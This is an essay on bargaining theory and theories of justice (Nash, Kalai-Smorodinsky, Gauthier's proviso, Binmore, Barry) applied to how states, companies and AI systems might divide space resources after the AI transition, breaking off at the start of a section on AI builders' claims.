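# Bargaining power and the disagreement point in dividing the long-term future

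## What is to be divided, and how bargaining theory assigns shares

Bargaining theory is a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of how decision-makers with different aims interact. It covers situations in which every party would gain from an agreement but each would prefer different terms, such as a union and a firm settling wages or two countries sharing a fishing ground. In the standard models, a party's share depends on what it would get if the talks failed, which economists call the disagreement point. A party with a good disagreement point can hold out for more.

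The resources of space may pose the same problem on a much larger scale. As *How to Make the Future Better* points out, almost everything that anyone will ever use lies outside the solar system, and nobody owns it. Advanced AI could bring it within reach by speeding up science and industry. States, companies and perhaps AI systems would then negotiate over it from whatever positions they held around the AI transition, the period in which AI systems overtake humans in most economically and militarily important work. If the standard bargaining models are right, a lead of a few years could fix shares for billions of years. People disagree about whether it should.

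### How much there is, and why early claims might last

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so nothing that leaves Earth today can ever get beyond a certain distance. The philosopher Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years and calls everything within it the affectable universe. He estimates that it holds about 20 billion galaxies (17.5 billion before he rounds up for uncertainty) and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives a radius of 16.6 billion light years.

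These are upper limits. A fleet that travels at a tenth of the speed of light covers a tenth of the distance and reaches only a thousandth of the matter, because volume grows with the cube of distance. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and Ord doubts that anyone could use much of it. His limits also depend on the standard cosmological model, and they may not hold at all if the expansion of space is not accelerating.

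Reaching other galaxies may take less energy than one might expect. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated what it would take to send self-copying probes directly to every galaxy in range. Probes that start at half the speed of light could reach 116 million galaxies, rising to 762 million at 80% and 4.13 billion at 99%. (These counts are lower than Ord's scaling implies, partly because the probes coast and lose speed as space expands, and partly because the counts include only bright galaxies.) With a payload of 30 grams per probe, the whole launch would take at most six hours of the Sun's output, provided that someone had first surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. With 500-ton payloads, it could take 11,400 years of that output. These plans are theoretical, but if they are even roughly right, one well-placed party could claim nearly everything at about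 the same time instead of spreading gradually from star to star.

Humanity as a whole has little reason to hurry, so the pressure to do so comes from rivals. About three galaxies become unreachable each year, or one in five billion of those still reachable, and by Ord's figures a delay of ten million years would lose about 0.2% of the total.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives two main reasons why an early claim would hold. Star systems may be far easier to defend than to conquer, in which case whoever holds one can keep it indefinitely. AI systems could also enforce a treaty long after its signatories were gone, if each side could verify that the other's police and military AIs were loyal to its terms. The first allocation would then matter a great deal. "Finders keepers" would favour whoever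 had the most power at the time of settlement, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. The results of a more principled procedure would last just as long, including any mistakes. Parties could trade star systems afterwards, but the first allocation would determine what each had to trade.

Distance also limits later renegotiation. If settlers spread outwards at 26% of the speed of light, half of the volume they eventually fill will be too far away for any signal to get back to the home galaxy, according to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*. Near the speed of light, the share rises to seven eighths. Nobody at home could renegotiate with settlers in those regions, so the first ships would have to carry the terms with them.

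The same result could come about more directly within the solar system, where the available energy is about a billion times what Earth receives from the Sun. *How to Make the Future Better* raises the possibility that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could take enough of this energy to outgrow everyone else without using force.

There are reasons to doubt that a first division would last. Defenders have had the advantage before, with castles and again with trenches, and each time attackers found a way to overcome it. Forethought concedes this, and its case for space rests on weapons that nobody has built. Property rights may not last either. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, part of a current dispute over lasting inequality in cosmic wealth, notes that some people expect them not to survive the AI transition, and cites *On Owning Galaxies* for the argument.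 Yet *On Owning Galaxies* also describes a path on which money could keep its value, partly because the people in AI companies and policy-making are rich and have a stake in the existing order, and partly because nobody has time to change it. Persistence is therefore a conjecture, but so much is at stake that the terms of a first division can matter a great deal even if it is not certain to last.

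### Feasible set, disagreement point and surplus

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician Nash (1950) reduced a negotiation to two things. The first is the feasible set, which contains every combination of utilities the parties could reach by agreement. Utility is a number that measures how strongly a party prefers one outcome to another, including gambles. An even chance of something good or something worthless has half the utility of the good thing for certain. Because the parties can always agree to choose between two deals by lottery, every point on a straight line between two feasible points is also feasible.

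The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, and the surplus is whatever an agreement adds beyond it. Nash's first treatment covered only cases in which neither side can affect the other without the other's consent, so it leaves out threats that a party makes to shift the disagreement point.

The disagreement point for space resources is not obvious. It could be a standoff, a war or a race to settle first. It can also change over time, so when the parties bargain can matter as much as how strong they are. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a world in which nobody makes early deals, one major power pulls ahead, and the others are left with nothing when it is too late to negotiate. The losers' disagreement point is zero once the race is over. But while the winner is still unknown, a party with a 30% chance of winning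 everything has a disagreement point of 30 out of 100, assuming twice the resources are twice as good for it.

In the simplest case, A and B divide 100 units of resources, and each unit is worth one unit of utility to whoever holds it. If disagreement would leave both with nothing, the disagreement point is (0, 0), the surplus is 100, and each gets 50. If instead A would secure 60 units and B 10 without a deal, with the remaining 30 wasted in the struggle, the surplus is only 30. Each party gets half of the surplus on top of its fallback, so A gets 75 and B gets 25.

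A and B gain equally from that agreement, 15 units each. A's whole advantage comes from the disagreement point. In general, with d₁ and d₂ for the two fallbacks, A's share of the 100 units is

50 + (d₁ − d₂) / 2

and only the difference between the fallbacks counts. Two parties who could each secure 40 units alone divide the total exactly as two parties who could secure nothing. And A does just as well out of a two-unit loss to B's fallback as out of a two-unit gain to its own.

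### Three solutions and their axioms

An equal split of the surplus looks obvious when both parties value every unit alike, but when they don't, "equal" needs a definition. Economists have approached this by listing properties, called axioms, that a reasonable rule should have, and then proving that only one rule has them all.

The Nash solution follows from four. Under efficiency, the parties never settle on a deal when another would be better for both. Symmetry says that if nothing in the problem distinguishes the parties, they gain equally. Scale invariance means that the outcome does not change when someone measures a party's utility in different units or from a different zero. The fourth axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, concerns options that drop out: if the parties would choose a certain deal from a large set, they should still choose it after some of the other deals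 become unavailable. Only one rule satisfies all four. With u₁ and u₂ for the parties' utilities, it is the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

the product of the two gains over the disagreement point.

Nash's proof first rescales both utilities so that the disagreement point is at (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because the straight line from (1, 1) to such a deal would contain points with a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has (1, 1) on its outer edge. If the square were the feasible set, (1, 1) would be the only efficient and symmetric solution. The real feasible set lies within the square and still contains (1, 1), so by independence (1, 1) is its solution too.

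Because of scale invariance, comparing the sizes of the two utility gains doesn't show who did better. In one of Nash's examples, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten raises his gain to 50, but the rule still selects the same swap. Applying the rule therefore doesn't require judging whether a toy means more to Bill than a bat does to Jack.

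Independence is the axiom most open to objection. For example, a joint project's best balanced plan might be worth 75 to each party, while either could have 100 if the other took nothing. The Nash solution is (75, 75). Then the technology improves, so that B can get at least as much as before at any given level of A's utility, and a new plan gives A the full 100 and B 70. The Nash solution moves to (100, 70), which leaves B worse off even though B's opportunities have improved.

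Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence with a monotonicity axiom, which requires that a party not lose when the feasible set grows in its favour in the way just described. Again, only one rule satisfies all the axioms. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement that gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have made if the other got no more than its disagreement payoff. In the joint project, both parties' payoffs rise from 75 to about 76.9.

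The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also has an odd consequence. In the first example, A and B divide 100 units from a disagreement point of (0, 0). If a treaty forbids B from holding more than half, the Nash solution stays at 50/50, because the treaty removes only deals that the parties were not going to choose. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A now gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3, because the most B could get has dropped to 50 while the most A could get is still 100. Whether this is sensible depends on whether a party's claim should shrink when the most it could get falls, even if it was never going to get that much.

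The egalitarian solution, which Kalai characterised in 1977, is the efficient agreement at which both parties' gains are equal, u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂. Surveys such as *Bargaining and the theory of cooperative games* cover it alongside the other two solutions. It satisfies a stronger monotonicity axiom, under which no party loses when the feasible set grows and the disagreement point stays the same. However, it is not scale invariant. Comparing the gains requires putting both parties' utilities on a common scale, which the parties' own choices do not determine.

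### Where the solutions come apart

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an essay on bargaining between agents, explains why the three rules agree in the linear example. When the parties have enough of something they both value linearly, such as money over moderate amounts, they can use it to compensate each other for any move along the edge of the feasible set. This makes the edge a straight line, so the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both maximize the total and split the surplus equally. The egalitarian solution does the same when money is the common scale.

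The essay's example shows that allowing payments can greatly change the outcome. Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens, each of which Alice can exchange for one cent and Bob for $10 million. If they can trade only tokens, both scale-invariant rules give them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. Allowing payments changes only the feasible set, but Bob then takes every token, collects $1 billion and gives half of it to Alice.

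In the next example, the edge is curved. A's utility equals its share of the resources, x. B gets the rest, and its utility is the square root of that share, √(1 − x), so a quarter of the resources gives B half its maximum utility. The disagreement point is zero for both, and neither has money to pay the other.

The Nash solution maximises x√(1 − x), which peaks at x = 2/3, so B gets 33.3% of the resources. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its maximum utility. That maximum is 1 for both parties, so x = √(1 − x), which gives x = 0.618 and leaves B with 38.2%. The egalitarian solution requires equal gains, which here gives the same equation, so B again gets 38.2%.

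Doubling B's utility numbers does not change the shares under the two scale-invariant rules. Under the egalitarian solution, however, the condition becomes x = 2√(1 − x), and B's share falls to 17.2%.

B's share of the resources, in per cent, across the examples:

| | Linear, disagreement at (0, 0) | Linear, disagreement at (60, 10) | Curved | Curved, B's scale doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 25 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
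| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 50 | 25 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Egalitarian | 50 | 25 | 38.2 | 17.2 |

The egalitarian rule is meant to produce the drop to 17.2%. If B really does get twice as much satisfaction from any given share, B needs fewer resources to stay level with A. But it is hard to know whether B does. Someone has to decide how to compare the two parties' satisfaction, and in this example that decision shifts more than a fifth of all the resources.

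B receives less than half under all three rules, despite having the same fallback as A, because B's utility is concave. Economists also use concave utility to represent risk aversion, so theorems about how risk-averse bargainers fare apply here.

### Bargaining weights and patience

So far the disagreement point has been the only channel for power. Economists often add another, a bargaining weight, which tilts the solution towards one party without touching the disagreement point. With a weight α between 0 and 1 for the first party, the weighted Nash solution maximises

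(u₁ − d₁)^α × (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − α)

and on a straight edge the first party simply receives its fallback plus the fraction α of the surplus. In an example from the textbook chapter *Bargaining Theory*, a union and a firm divide $10 million. The union would get $1 million without a deal and the firm $2 million, so the surplus is $7 million. Strong labour laws give the union a weight of 0.6, and it comes away with 1 + 0.6 × 7 = $5.2 million.

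Weights make it hard to infer power from a division. A gets 75 of the 100 units if the fallback is (60, 10) and the weights are equal, but also if the fallback is (0, 0) and A's weight is 0.75. An observer who sees only the division cannot tell whether A's share came from a better fallback or a larger weight.

Where would a weight come from? One answer is patience. In the model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties take turns to propose a division, and each round of delay makes the prize worth less to them. A party's discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much of the value survives a round of waiting. Suppose A keeps x when A proposes, and B keeps y when B proposes. A has to offer B just enough to make waiting pointless, so 1 − x = δ₂y. By the same reasoning 1 − y = δ₁x. Solve the two equations and the first proposer's share is

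x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

and in equilibrium the other party accepts at once. With both factors at 0.9, the first proposer gets 52.6%, a small reward for going first. With 0.95 against 0.8, the more patient party, moving first, gets 83.3%. When rounds follow each other quickly the advantage of going first disappears and only relative impatience is left. *Bargaining Theory* has a firm that discounts the future at 5% a year facing a union that discounts it at 10%, with weekly offers, and the firm takes two thirds.

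If lost galaxies were the only harm from delay, each side would lose about one part in five billion by waiting a year, and the formula would divide the galaxies almost exactly evenly. Any difference in patience would have to come from the parties themselves. For example, a leader might want results within a lifetime, or a government might expect its rival to be stronger next year.

The division also depends on whether the fallback payoffs come from leaving by choice or from a breakdown that neither side chooses. Suppose first that A and B would get 60 and 10 by leaving for good, and that each is free to keep negotiating instead. Two equally patient parties would otherwise split the 100 units evenly. Because A can get 60 by leaving, B has to raise A's share from 50 to 60, but no further. B can't credibly threaten to leave for 10 when staying brings 40, so the result is 60/40. Suppose instead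 that the talks might collapse at any moment without either side choosing it, leaving A with 60 and B with 10. That risk is present in every round, and the result is 75/25, the Nash solution again. A power that could settle its own region of space and ignore everyone else is in the first situation. Parties who fear that stalled talks will lead to a race are closer to the second.

In *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, Esteban and Sákovics (2008) object that the standard theory counts power twice, in the disagreement point and in the weights, without connecting the two, although both presumably reflect the same strengths. Their example is a pair of siblings with ten euros to divide. A legal fight would waste seven, leaving two for the stronger sibling and one for the weaker. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions split the seven-euro surplus evenly, for totals of 5.5 and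 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics see no reason why the stronger sibling should lose the advantage when the surplus is divided. The siblings can first agree to take the two euros and one euro that a fight would bring them. If they fought over the remaining seven, the stronger sibling would again get twice as much as the weaker, so they can again agree to take what a fight would bring each of them. Repeating this until nothing is left gives the stronger sibling 6.67 euros and the weaker 3.33.

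If the same process is used to divide 100 units with a fallback of (60, 10), and every later dispute would waste the same proportion and favour A by the same six to one, A ends up with 85.7. This result depends heavily on the assumption that later disputes would follow that pattern, and on the assumption that each partial settlement is binding. A's share does depend on the disagreement point, but the same pair of fallback figures has now produced 60, 75 and 85.7 for A, depending on what happens if bargaining fails and whether bargaining strength carries over into the division of the surplus.

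### What will happen, what is rational, what is just

A result such as 75/25 can be a forecast of what A and B will do, a description of what perfectly rational parties would do in their place, or a judgement about what each ought to have.

Nash's wording shows how easily a prediction about bargaining can be confused with a judgment about fairness. He assumes two highly rational individuals with full knowledge of each other's preferences, and asks how much satisfaction each "should expect to get". He also calls the points on which they might agree "fair bargains". For Nash, the symmetry axiom expresses equal bargaining skill, although it sounds like a principle of moral equality. Someone can therefore accept the axiom as a description of evenly matched negotiators without accepting that a 75/25 split is fair.

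A forecast of how people will bargain can also differ from a prescription for how they should bargain if they are rational. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. A rational responder who cares only about money would accept a cent, but *Bargaining Theory* reports that real proposers usually offer 40 to 50%. AI negotiators may not follow the theory more closely than people do. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* counts negotiations over norms for space settlement as bargaining, and considers AI systems that could commit themselves in ways humans cannot. Its model does not imply that they would reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no party could do better by changing only its own strategy.

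All three questions came up in the discussion beneath *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, where the participants agreed about the arithmetic but disagreed about how luck, effort and who needed whom should affect the shares. One commenter held that a purely rational Alice should not expect more than a dollar of Bob's billion, because a dollar is the most she could make from the tokens herself. The essay's author wanted an even split, because the billion could not exist without both of them. Another commenter objected to giving no weight to Bob's better exchange rate. The author replied that Bob had only been lucky, but that if he had paid heavily to acquire the ability, he should recover his costs before he and Alice shared the rest.

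Esteban and Sákovics separate prediction from moral judgement more strictly than most theorists do. Their theory predicts what agreements parties will reach, in the spirit of Thomas Hobbes, who held that any social contract reflects what its members could get without one. They apply moral judgement to the starting conditions, not to the bargain that follows from them. If A's 60 units came from theft, 75/25 may still be an accurate forecast, but we would still need to decide what A and B should do about the theft.

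There are four competing views about what should determine each party's share. The first, which philosophers call justice as mutual advantage, is that shares should follow power, so just terms are those that self-interested parties would accept given what each could get without agreement. The second is that shares should depend on contribution, so those who build advanced AI deserve more of what it makes available. The third starts from equal standing and holds, in the version known as justice as impartiality, that just terms are those that nobody, strong or weak, could reasonably reject. The fourth still uses bargaining but replaces the actual disagreement point with a lottery, so each party starts from what it would expect to get if one of them, drawn at random, decided everything.

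## The view that shares should follow power

Defenders of justice as mutual advantage want a morality that gives everyone a reason to comply, including those who care about nobody else. A treaty over space might have to bind rival states, companies and AI systems that have no values in common. Each still has a reason to keep a deal that leaves it better off than no deal. Asking a strong party to accept less for the sake of equality works only if that party already values equality. Defenders of the view can still condemn broken promises and theft between parties to an agreement, because everyone does better when nobody does these things, but they hold that the strong may use their strength when setting the terms.

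This view starts from an argument in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argued that people without a government live in a state of war, and that it is rational for each of them to seek peace as long as there is hope of it. When there is no hope, they may use "all helps, and advantages of Warre" (quoted in Esteban and Sákovics). Hobbes also thought people roughly equal in strength, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies, so he expected them to accept roughly equal terms. Without that rough equality, the same reasoning leads to unequal terms.

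In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume argues that respect for possessions can arise without a contract. Neighbours find by trial and error that each does better by leaving the others' possessions alone, as long as the others do the same. The obvious first rule is that people keep what they already have. This rule is easy to settle on because nobody has to judge who deserves what, but it also lets people keep anything they seized earlier.

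### Two musicians and a threat

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite was the first to work out such a bargain in numbers. In Braithwaite (1955), a classical pianist and a jazz trumpeter live next door to each other, and each disturbs the other by playing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives these utilities for Luke, the pianist, and Matthew, the trumpeter:

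| | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

If the talks fail and both men play, the disagreement point is (0, 1/9). The din is the worst outcome for Luke, but Matthew prefers it to silence, so Matthew is in a better position to hold out.

They can share the evenings. If Luke plays on a fraction t of them and Matthew on the rest, their utilities are (1 + t)/2 and 1 − 7t/9. The Nash solution gives Luke one evening in 14, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives him 4 in 11. If the two columns of the table are on a common scale, the egalitarian solution gives him 7 in 23. Braithwaite derived his own common scale from the geometry of a parabola and gave Luke 17 evenings in 43. That geometry seems a weak reason for Luke to accept the division, but Matthew gets most of the evenings under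 all four rules.

Suppose the landlord now forbids either man to play until they agree. The disagreement point becomes silence, (1/6, 0), and Luke's share under the Nash solution rises from 7% to 31%, although neither man's tastes have changed.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. Matthew gets more evenings because he minds the noise less, which seems unrelated to what he is owed. Rawls thought that bargaining theory could not explain fairness until someone specified a morally acceptable starting position.

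One reply is that wage negotiations and trade deals also reflect bargaining power, and few people call every result unjust. A more ambitious reply is that if morality exists to make everyone better off, its terms have to reflect what each person could get without it. On this view, Rawls needs an argument, because the intuition alone begs the question.

The musicians' payoffs are evidence against the ambitious reply. Every division of the evenings leaves both men better off than if both play. Even if Luke played every night, Matthew would get 2/9 instead of 1/9. An equal split gives Luke 0.75 and Matthew 0.61. Since all of these divisions are mutually advantageous, giving Matthew the larger share requires a further assumption.

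### Gauthier's bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to supply the acceptable starting position that Rawls had asked for, using only self-interest. His theory has to explain how rational people would divide the gains from cooperation, why they would keep to the deal, and where the bargaining should start.

On the division, each party first claims the most it could get without pushing anyone else below the disagreement point. The parties then make concessions until their claims are compatible. Gauthier measures each concession as a fraction of what the party had at stake:

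(claim − outcome) / (claim − disagreement payoff)

A party that gives up nothing has a relative concession of 0, and one that gives up its entire possible gain has a relative concession of 1. Gauthier argues that rational bargainers would pick the deal in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible, because nobody can expect an equally rational person to concede more than they would themselves. With two parties, this principle, which he called minimax relative concession, gives the same result as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In the earlier example with the curved edge, each party concedes 38.2% of its claim. With three or more parties the two rules can differ, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, because Gauthier's rule maximizes the smallest fraction of its possible gain that any party receives, without requiring these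 fractions to be equal.

None of this answers Rawls, because the result still depends on the disagreement point. The economist James Buchanan put that point where the parties would end up after preying on each other and defending themselves, while the game theorist John Harsanyi put it where they would end up if each carried out its most effective threat. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, rejects both.

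He explains why with a story about masters and slaves. The masters live off the slaves' work but have to spend resources on coercing them, and the slaves suffer under the coercion. Both groups would gain if the masters freed the slaves and the slaves went on serving voluntarily. Suppose, for illustration, that slavery yields 60 units for the masters and 10 for the slaves, and that coercion wastes another 30. The disagreement point is the same as in the example of A and B, so an even split of the surplus again gives 75/25. The masters agree, free the slaves and dismantle the machinery of coercion. The former slaves then stop serving, because coercion was their only reason for accepting such terms.

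Gauthier concludes that the parties must remove the gains from coercion before they start to bargain. His rule for this, the proviso, is adapted from John Locke's condition that anyone who takes land should leave "enough, and as good" for others. Applying it means comparing what each party has now with what it would have if the other were absent. If one party has made itself better off by making the other worse off, that gain does not count towards its disagreement payoff. The proviso has an exception for people who can avoid a loss to themselves only by imposing one on somebody else.

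Suppose the masters would have 10 units and the slaves 30 if they lived apart. Slavery has given the masters 50 more than that and the slaves 20 less, so it violates the proviso. Bargaining therefore starts at (10, 30), the surplus is 60, and an even split gives the masters 40 and the slaves 60. The proviso has moved 35 of the 100 units from the masters to the slaves, even though the rule for dividing the surplus is the same.

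### What the proviso permits

The proviso does not forbid all harm. In one of Gauthier's examples, someone dumps waste into a river and ruins the water for a neighbour downstream. If they have no other dealings, this need not violate the proviso, because the polluter is no better off than if the neighbour did not exist. The same test seems to allow Matthew's trumpet playing, which makes Luke worse off, because Matthew could still play every evening without Luke next door. Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints*, also notes that the proviso forbids worsening someone's situation but does not require improving it.

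The proviso also works poorly for resources that nobody made. Buchanan imagined a world in which the only scarce good falls from the sky onto two people, who can each try to take what fell on the other. Gauthier thinks that a rational agreement would let each keep what fell on them. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, asks why it should matter whom the good fell on. If the other person had been absent, the taker could have picked the good up off the ground. The taker therefore gains nothing from the other person's existence, so the proviso does not forbid taking it.

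Gauthier's answer for land is that private holdings can benefit everyone. On an island that several families use in common, Eve fences off a plot and farms it intensively. She needs less land than before, and her neighbours gain from the land she leaves and from trading with her. Anyone who returned her plot to common use would be benefiting at the others' expense. Torek replies that all these benefits come from Eve's secure tenure, which consists in other people keeping off her plot, and that Gauthier is still trying to prove they have a duty to keep off. Torek adds that if Eve took the best soil, a neighbour left with poor soil could take enough of Eve's crop to make up the difference, since the neighbour would only be getting back what she would have had without Eve.

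Galaxies are more like the good that falls from the sky than like Eve's crops. A power that rushed to claim them would leave its rivals worse off, but it would have been free to claim them all if it had no rivals. If Torek is right, the proviso allows this rush but gives the winner no exclusive right to what it claims. The proviso would still rule out extortion, such as threatening to destroy a rival's settlements unless the rival paid.

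### Whether self-interest leads to the proviso

Gauthier gives two arguments that a self-interested person would insist on the proviso. First, the threat behind a coerced bargain is unreal, because going back to predation would benefit nobody. Second, paying tribute to a former predator rewards predation and encourages others to try it. He concludes that rational people would comply only with deals that start from a position free of coercion. He says other deals tend to be unstable and last only with the support of ideology, historical accident or unequal technology.

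The first argument depends on whether the strong party can still use force after signing. In the example with the masters, slavery is worse for both groups than the 75/25 bargain. But once the former slaves stop serving, the masters drop from 75 to 10, and restoring slavery would get them 60. If the masters kept their weapons, they can credibly threaten to do so, which gives the former slaves a selfish reason to keep accepting 25 instead of falling back to 10. The slaves in Gauthier's story can walk away because the masters gave up their power when they signed. A state that signs a treaty over space but keeps its arsenal has not given up its power, and unequal technology may be what keeps its treaty in force.

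The masters' payoffs are a bigger problem for Gauthier. Masters get 40 on the terms that follow from the proviso, but slavery already gives them 60, so self-interested masters will keep their slaves however firmly the slaves refuse any other bargain. Gauthier can answer that the proviso is meant for people who expect to cooperate and have not yet enslaved anyone, and that nobody should prey on others as a prelude to bargaining. This is more plausible, but it makes the proviso rational only for those who expect to gain more from cooperation than from conquest, and a party confident of winning may not expect that.

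Koons (1994) makes a different argument against the proviso, treating the definition of fairness as a coordination problem in which people mainly need to settle on the same standard as everyone else. If that is right, a population whose members all complied only with deals that started from current holdings could be just as stable as one that insisted on Gauthier's proviso.

Gauthier later changed his account of rationality. Hurley, in *Rational Deliberation*, a review of his collected essays, traces the change through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither confesses than if both do. On the standard theory, rational prisoners confess. The later Gauthier disagrees, and thinks rational people cooperate to reach an outcome that leaves no available benefit unclaimed. He kept the proviso, his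 ban on taking advantage, and his rule for dividing the gains, but he no longer treated a person's own benefit as the only source of reasons. He also used the theory to criticize existing power, complaining that in most societies an elite group of men takes the largest share. The revision makes the proviso easier to defend, but it means that Gauthier no longer derives justice from self-interest alone, as he had hoped to do.

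### Binmore on why fairness bends to power

The economist Ken Binmore wants to explain how fairness evolved, not to show that the strong ought to accept anything. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) points out that animals that share food insure themselves against hunger, so sharing can spread without any moral motive. But there are usually many stable ways to share, and Binmore thinks fairness norms evolved as a quick way to choose one without a fight.

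In Binmore's theory, set out at length in *Natural Justice* (2005), people decide what is fair by imagining that they don't know which role they will occupy. This requires a scale for comparing one person's gains with another's, which they learn from their culture. When nobody outside the group can enforce a deal, the result is the egalitarian solution on that scale. The scale changes over generations as people copy those who do well out of it. Binmore argues that it eventually settles where the egalitarian solution coincides with the Nash solution, so people end up with what open bargaining would have given them.

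In the example with the curved edge, a small change of scale is enough to make the egalitarian solution match the Nash solution. If people come to count each unit of B's utility as about 1.15 units, both solutions give B a third of the resources, and everyone can still believe that they divide the gains equally.

Some modelling supports the idea that fairness can evolve without anyone intending it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms simulated populations whose members repeatedly meet in pairs and claim a third, a half or two thirds of a prize, getting nothing if their claims add up to more than the whole. More successful claims spread. In 10,000 runs from random starting points, 62% ended with everyone claiming half. Most of the others settled into a mixture of players claiming a third and players claiming two thirds. But Skyrms's players all have the same power, so his results provide little evidence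 about bargaining between people with unequal power, where Binmore's theory makes its most distinctive prediction.

Even if the prediction is correct, it doesn't follow that norms should follow power. Binmore would say that a reformer has to choose among arrangements that people will keep to, and that recommending any other is a waste of effort. This seriously constrains reform, but how much it rules out depends on how many arrangements are stable.

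### What stability requires

A diplomat would probably give the most weight to the argument from stability. According to this argument, a strong party that receives less than it could take will sooner or later take more. Esteban and Sákovics build their theory on a version of this point, that a rational party will provoke disagreement if it does worse under an agreement than it would under disagreement.

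If the disagreement point is (60, 10), a stable division must give A at least 60 of the 100 units and B at least 10. This rules out an equal split of the total but allows anything from 60/40 to 90/10, so the 75/25 division needs some justification other than stability.

A defender might appeal to uncertainty about whose position will improve. Under a 60/40 deal, A has nothing to lose by walking out, so any small improvement in its position would break the agreement. At 75/25, each party is 15 units better off than its fallback, and any other division would leave one of them with a smaller gain. If nobody knows whose position will improve, 75/25 is therefore the hardest deal to upset. This is a good argument for splitting the surplus evenly, but if A's fallback later rises from 60 to 80, A has a reason to break the 75/25 deal too. Relative power could change quickly during the AI transition,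 so a division that matched power on the day of signing might not match it for long.

If AI systems could hold the parties to a treaty permanently, A would need a reason to sign but not a new reason each year to comply. Power would then matter only when the parties signed. An equal division could last indefinitely if A accepted it before gaining the means to take 60.

With more than two parties, groups might also break away, so a stable deal must give every possible coalition at least what it could secure by itself. A rule has a related property, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls reapplication stability, if some of the parties could pool their shares and divide them again by the same rule without any of them ending up worse off. The Nash solution has this property, but Gauthier's rule does not. A Nash-based contract may therefore be more likely to last when new members join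 or new technologies appear, although the Nash solution can leave a party with less when there is more to divide.

In *Theories of Justice* (1989), the political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished justice as mutual advantage from justice as impartiality, which he favoured, and used Braithwaite's musicians to show the difference. An impartial arbitrator would have no reason to give Matthew extra evenings for being able to stand the noise. Barry argued that people appeal to justice precisely when they want a standard that does not simply reflect who has more power. He also thought that mutual advantage offers the wrong motive, and doubted that self-interest could hold an agreement together at all, because someone who keeps agreements only out of self-interest will cheat when cheating benefits them more. He further objected that the theory gives no claim on others to people who have nothing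 to offer.

A defender can answer the first charge by denying that ordinary usage settles the matter. If Binmore is right, what people ordinarily call fair already reflects past bargaining power. But this explains the usage without justifying it. Most people who learned that old threats had shaped their idea of fairness would probably want to revise it. The usual answer on cheating is that parties who expect to deal with each other again have a reputation to protect. Gauthier added that people benefit from being disposed to keep fair agreements, if others can recognise this disposition and choose to work with those who have it. Critics doubt that anyone can recognise it reliably. Treaties with good verification would reduce that problem, but only for breaches that inspectors can detect, and a party strong enough to ignore the inspectors would need another reason to comply.

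### Continuity as one aim among several

A policy can give existing positions some weight without letting them settle everything. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) do this by including continuity among their aims for governing the arrival of superintelligent AI. Continuity means keeping enough order and institutional stability for people to make deals and maintain safety nets, and preventing two kinds of upheaval from being larger than necessary. They call these concentration, where wealth and power end up in fewer hands, and permutation, where wealth and power end up in different hands, so that a person's position after the transition has little to do with their position before it.

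They think both kinds are more likely than usual to be extreme during an AI transition, for example if the first developer gains a decisive lead or if income shifts from workers to owners of capital. They don't claim that every reader should object to the upheaval. Someone might object because of a social contract theory, or because they expect to lose from it.

This is a much weaker commitment than grandfathering, which would allot future shares in proportion to what each party already holds. On the same list, the three propose that everyone exposed to the risks of the transition should get some of the benefits, and that values which need only a tiny fraction of the resources should get that fraction. Continuity can also conflict with justice as mutual advantage. A company that suddenly gained the power to take most of space could demand most of it in a bargain struck at that moment. Continuity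 counts against granting that demand, because the resulting distribution would be concentrated and unrelated to earlier holdings.

Their case shares one argument with that of the bargaining theorists. Nobody yet knows who will win, and most people would rather have a moderate amount for certain than gamble on a fortune. Suppose two rivals each have an even chance of winning everything, and each one's utility is the square root of its share. The gamble gives each an expected utility of 0.5, while a guaranteed half of the resources gives each 0.71. Both would gain by agreeing to an equal split in advance, although the winner would have no selfish reason to offer the same terms afterwards.

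## The view that builders of advanced AI deserve a larger share

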